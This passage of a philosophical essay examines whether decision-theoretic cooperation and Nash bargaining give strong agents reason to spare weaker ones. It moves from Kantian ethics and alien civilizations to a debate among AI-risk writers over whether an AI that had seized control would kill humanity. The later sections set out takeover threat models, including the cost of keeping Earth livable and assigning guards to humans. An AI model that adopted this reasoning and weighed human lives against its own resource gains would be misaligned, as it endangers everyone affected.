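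Korsgaard thinks infants count too, because they are rational beings whose reason hasn't developed yet. She says something similar about people with dementia. Her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace* distinguishes a being that should function rationally but can't from a being of a different kind. On this view, whether someone counts depends on what kind of being they are, whereas Oesterheld's exclusion depends on how they actually decide.

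Kant did exclude animals. He thought we may kill them if we do it quickly and painlessly, and may make them work as long as we don't strain them. He condemned people who shot their dogs and horses when they were no longer useful. But he thought we owe this restraint to ourselves, not to the animals, because cruelty dulls the sympathy that helps us treat people well.

Birch (2019) says in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* that Kantians have "struggled terribly" to explain how we could owe anything to animals. Korsgaard thinks Kant's own arguments point to an answer. Animals can't make laws for us, but we may still have obligations to them, just as the law protects babies even though they can't vote. So her argument from the interests we share with animals can still succeed. Sebo (2019) summarizes Korsgaard's later book as arguing that anyone who values anything must value all sentient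 beings as ends.

The newcomers could tailor this argument too, by saying that their ends are worth pursuing because the newcomers are strong. A Kantian could use the same check as with the strawberries. If the newcomers lost their strength, they would presumably still care about their ends, so strength isn't what makes those ends matter to them. The check works better here than it did for their maxim, because their strength is irrelevant to why they value themselves. But it doesn't answer the earlier objection that the newcomers can recognize their neighbours' reasons without sharing them.

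### Protection through someone else's concern

Someone a rule leaves out may still be safe if the people it protects care about her. Gauthier's bargainers owe nothing to animals, but one of them might well refuse to deal with anyone who kicked his dog.

In a much larger example, Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-loving extraterrestrials who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones every year. He suspects that many of the people who care about distant aliens at all would also care about the victims, and would think far less of the civilization for how it treats them. This would count in the victims' favour even if they knew nothing about decision theory. Likewise, he thinks many distant cooperators may have a low opinion of our civilization if we go on mistreating animals. In ECL, the newcomers would have a reason to spare their neighbours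 if enough partners cared about weak civilizations in this way.

But that reason depends on what the partners happen to value. Oesterheld accepts that some people might care only about the intelligent extraterrestrials. If most cooperators did, the same reasoning would give the newcomers no reason to help the victims. If most of them loved blood sports, it would favour breeding more victims. The cooperators could be equally good at decision theory in all these cases.

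Oesterheld compares superrational compromise to the behaviour of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who acts like a good Catholic because the people around her punish anyone who isn't one. Her reasoning is sound, but in Lutheran Sweden it would have led her to act like a good Lutheran instead.

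## How much the weaker party would receive

Even if the newcomers accept a rule that includes their neighbours, they still have to decide how much of the neighbours' land to leave them. It could be all of it or one small valley.

If two agents in exactly the same position choose alike, neither can get a better deal than the other. Agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so cooperation becomes a negotiation, as Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In his theory, agents can cooperate by adopting a shared belief about how their choices are linked, because the belief comes true if they all hold it. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both expect to choose alike will both cooperate. But if they have something to divide, the belief that they will share it equally could come true this way, and so could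 the belief that one of them will get nearly all of it. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing gains, and for his purposes he assumes one exists.

### Splitting the gain

The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. It then selects the possible agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point.

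Suppose a strong agent can get 99 units of some resource without an agreement and a weak agent can get nothing. Together they can produce 100 units and divide them however they like. If the strong agent's share is *x*, the product of their gains is

(*x* − 99)(100 − *x*).

This is largest when *x* is halfway between 99 and 100, so the strong agent gets 99.5 and the weak one gets 0.5. The solution divides the one extra unit evenly, but the strong agent also keeps the 99 its power already secured.

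Now suppose the strong agent can get all 100 units by eliminating the weak one and using its land. The disagreement point is then 100 for the strong agent and 0 for the weak one. Any agreement that gave the weak agent something would leave the strong one worse off, so they have nothing to bargain over.

More generally, let *S* be what the strong agent gets without an agreement, *W* what the weak one gets, and *T* the total they can produce together. If *T* is at least *S* + *W*, the weak agent receives

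(*T* − *S* + *W*) / 2.

Each extra unit that the strong agent could get without an agreement therefore takes half a unit from the weak one.

| Strong agent without agreement | Weak agent without agreement | Strong agent's share of 100 | Weak agent's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A different formula wouldn't help the weak agent much. Any method that leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement can give the weak agent at most 1 unit in the row that starts with 99, and nothing in the last row.

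The Nash solution also does not account for how badly the weak agent needs its share. If half a unit means survival and we multiply the weak agent's utility by a thousand to reflect that, every product of the two agents' gains is also multiplied by a thousand, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Nash intended this, because a utility scale describes one agent's preferences and has no unit in common with anyone else's.

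Need can even make the deal worse for the weaker agent. Suppose its utility is the square root of what it gets, so the first small gains matter most to it, while the strong agent values every unit equally. The weaker agent then gets only a third of the extra unit, because it is less willing to risk getting nothing.

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a natural meeting point for distant cooperators who can't negotiate. It follows from a few plausible conditions, and other reasoners might well find the same ones. One condition is that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. He admits that his view is a judgement about psychology and that he has no proof. Models of ordinary negotiation also support the Nash solution. If two parties take turns making offers, and the talks have a small chance of collapsing after each offer, they settle close to it.

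### Threats and outside options

Agents have a reason to change what would happen without an agreement, since so much depends on it. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players, whom I'll call Alice and Bob, get 3 each if they pursue their own interests. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But Bob could commit to a move that would leave him with 2 and Alice with −3. If that becomes the disagreement point, Bob gets 4.75 and Alice gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would have had if they had never bargained.

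Treutlein doubts that rational agents should give in to coercion like this. If he is right, the weak have some protection. Suppose the neighbours could live on 10 units on their own, and the newcomers threaten to burn the neighbours' fields, although doing so would gain the newcomers nothing. The neighbours could insist that bargaining start from 10 rather than zero.

But this doesn't help the neighbours if the newcomers would profit from eliminating them. Eliminating them is then what the newcomers would do anyway, not a threat that would hurt both sides. To protect the neighbours, the disagreement point would have to leave out whatever the newcomers could gain by force. Gauthier's rule against making others worse off would do that, but newcomers who need no bargain have no reason to follow it.

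### Leaving out the party that adds least

With three or more parties, the Nash solution can give a lot to a party who contributes little, but the others may then do better without that party. In an example from Treutlein, Alice, Bob and Carol can each get 3 alone. Alice and Bob can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. They could also do a lot for Carol, who can do very little for them. The Nash solution for all three gives Alice and Bob 4.33 each and Carol 5.67, so Alice and Bob would rather drop Carol. If they get 5 each and she gets the 3 she could have had alone, no group can do better by leaving.

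Treutlein thinks it is unfair for someone to gain a lot from a compromise while contributing very little. This seems reasonable if Carol contributes little because she is lazy, but much less convincing if she is the weaker civilization, with little to contribute.

Other people's cooperation can also leave a bystander worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alice and Bob get 5 each by pursuing separate goals, and Carol, who benefits from both, gets 15. If Alice and Bob pursue a shared goal instead, they get 8 each and Carol gets only 5. Similarly, two rival powers might both court a small country until they make peace and divide it between them.

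### Weights fixed before anyone knows their power

Oesterheld wants all cooperators to maximize the same "impartially weighted sum" of their utilities. How much a weak agent receives can depend heavily on the weights. If each agent's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources, maximizing the sum divides the resources in proportion to the weights. Two agents sharing 100 units would then get 50 each under equal weights. If the weights instead reflect what each agent controls, an agent that controls 99 units gets 99, one that controls 1 gets 1, and one that controls nothing gets nothing.

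Oesterheld doesn't think that impartiality always means giving everyone's wishes equal weight. In his example, a millionaire who made such a compromise with a beggar would spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and get very little back, so she has no reason to join. He suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain, or perhaps gains in proportion to the resources they put in. Treutlein also requires that everyone expect to gain. He rejects a method designed to give everyone equal voting power because, in his example, it makes one player lose 1 so that the other can gain 3.

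This requirement gives the strong agent a veto, and the weights then follow power much as the Nash solution does. But the time at which the agents must expect a gain matters a great deal. Oesterheld shows this with two people who will soon control a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the reverse is true for the other. Each can send either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other person.

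Before they know the flavour, they do best to agree that whoever likes it more will get all the cake. If a cake of the less-liked flavour is worth 1, this gives each an expected 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing, although she could have had a whole cake by ignoring the agreement. If they had waited until they knew the flavour, they would probably have sent each other 1.2 cakes. Oesterheld thinks they should commit to the earlier agreement, since both prefer it when they make it.

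The same reasoning applies to power. Suppose two civilizations with logarithmic utility will share 100 units and follow the same policy. If each thought beforehand that it had an even chance of being the strong one, the best policy is to split the units equally, even if the strong one could later get all 100 by eliminating the other. If each was 90 percent sure of being strong, the best policy gives the weak one 10 units. If each was 99.9 percent sure, the weak one gets 0.1 units.

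These amounts depend on diminishing returns. An agent that values its hundredth paperclip as much as its first is as happy with an even chance of 100 or none as with a certain 50. If such an agent was even slightly more likely to be strong than weak, the best policy gives everything to the stronger party. Fixing the weights early therefore does little for the weaker party when both sides want as much as possible and a unit is worth the same to each.

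### When sparing the weak costs almost nothing

The weaker party may need so little that the stronger would lose almost nothing by providing it. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the study of FairBot and PrudentBot, argues this in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guesses that an AI that had taken over would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly because it would have to keep the Earth livable, which might delay it by about a month. Like Greenblatt, he thinks a very weak preference for sparing people could then be enough for the AI to do so, and so could a weak decision-theoretic reason to cooperate. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would gladly spend more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

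Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light with $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, each about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the total. The comparison answers a cruder version of the argument, that an AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Arnault also couldn't buy everything that costs $77, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases.

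Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. But he gave it to causes he had chosen. Another commenter objected that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. That would matter to someone who respects property, but an agent that only counts what it ends up with has one unit fewer whether it leaves a unit alone or gives one away.

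Christiano and Yudkowsky are mostly answering different questions. If an agent has no reason at all to spare the weak, even a tiny gain is enough reason not to. If it has some reason, a tiny cost makes that reason much more likely to win. If sparing their neighbours costs the newcomers a billionth of their resources, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a hundredth of them as a punishment is reason enough to hold back. With no such chance, and no other reason, they should dig. (Matolcsi's simulators don't rely on restraint being nearly free, because they offer ten planets for one.)

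The strong agent would also have to weigh everything it gives up to help the weaker one. Christiano still thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, partly because an AI at war with a rival might not be able to spare even a few days. A delay that hardly affects the total resources available could determine which rival gets them. Another worry is that the human survivors might build a second AI. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, replied that the first AI could assign several guards to every human using only a small share of its resources.

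Soares argues that an AI could refuse even a share of 10<sup>−24</sup>, roughly one star system out of everything it could reach. For example, the newcomers promised to spare their neighbours in return for fuel. Under LDT, they should keep this promise only if the neighbours' decision to refuel them depended on whether they would keep it. The smaller the promised share, the weaker this dependence can be. If the fuel makes everything else possible, keeping a promise of half of all they will ever own requires a strong dependence, but keeping a promise of 10<sup>−24</sup> of it requires one only slightly stronger than 10<sup>−24</sup>.

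Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule out even such a weak link. He compares the evidence it would need to about 75 coin tosses, although 80 is closer. The AI could examine how people decided to release it and see that they never looked at the relevant part of its mind.

He is probably right that such a mind could gather that much evidence. But everything the AI learns about that decision may rest on the same few assumptions, unlike coin tosses, which are independent. If one of those assumptions is wrong, more evidence of the same kind won't help. The AI would also have to be almost perfectly sure that it had understood decision theory. Still, this doubt doesn't clearly favour the weaker party, because an agent that takes chances of 10<sup>−24</sup> seriously will find equally slight reasons to use the star for something else.

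A weak party gains most from being easy to help when the compromise already gives its goals some weight. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that cooperators should help each other's goals a lot when this sets back their own only a little, and should not harm each other's goals for a small gain. Suppose sparing the neighbours advances their goals a billion times as much as it sets back the newcomers' goals. The newcomers should then spare them if the neighbours' goals have more than a billionth of the weight of their own. The exact weights matter much less here than they did for dividing 100 units, unless the neighbours' weight is zero.

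A stronger party with only a very weak reason to show mercy may also choose the form that takes the fewest resources. For example, newcomers who expected to meet the kind of alien buyers Soares describes could keep a recording of every mind on the planet and still dig up the cities.
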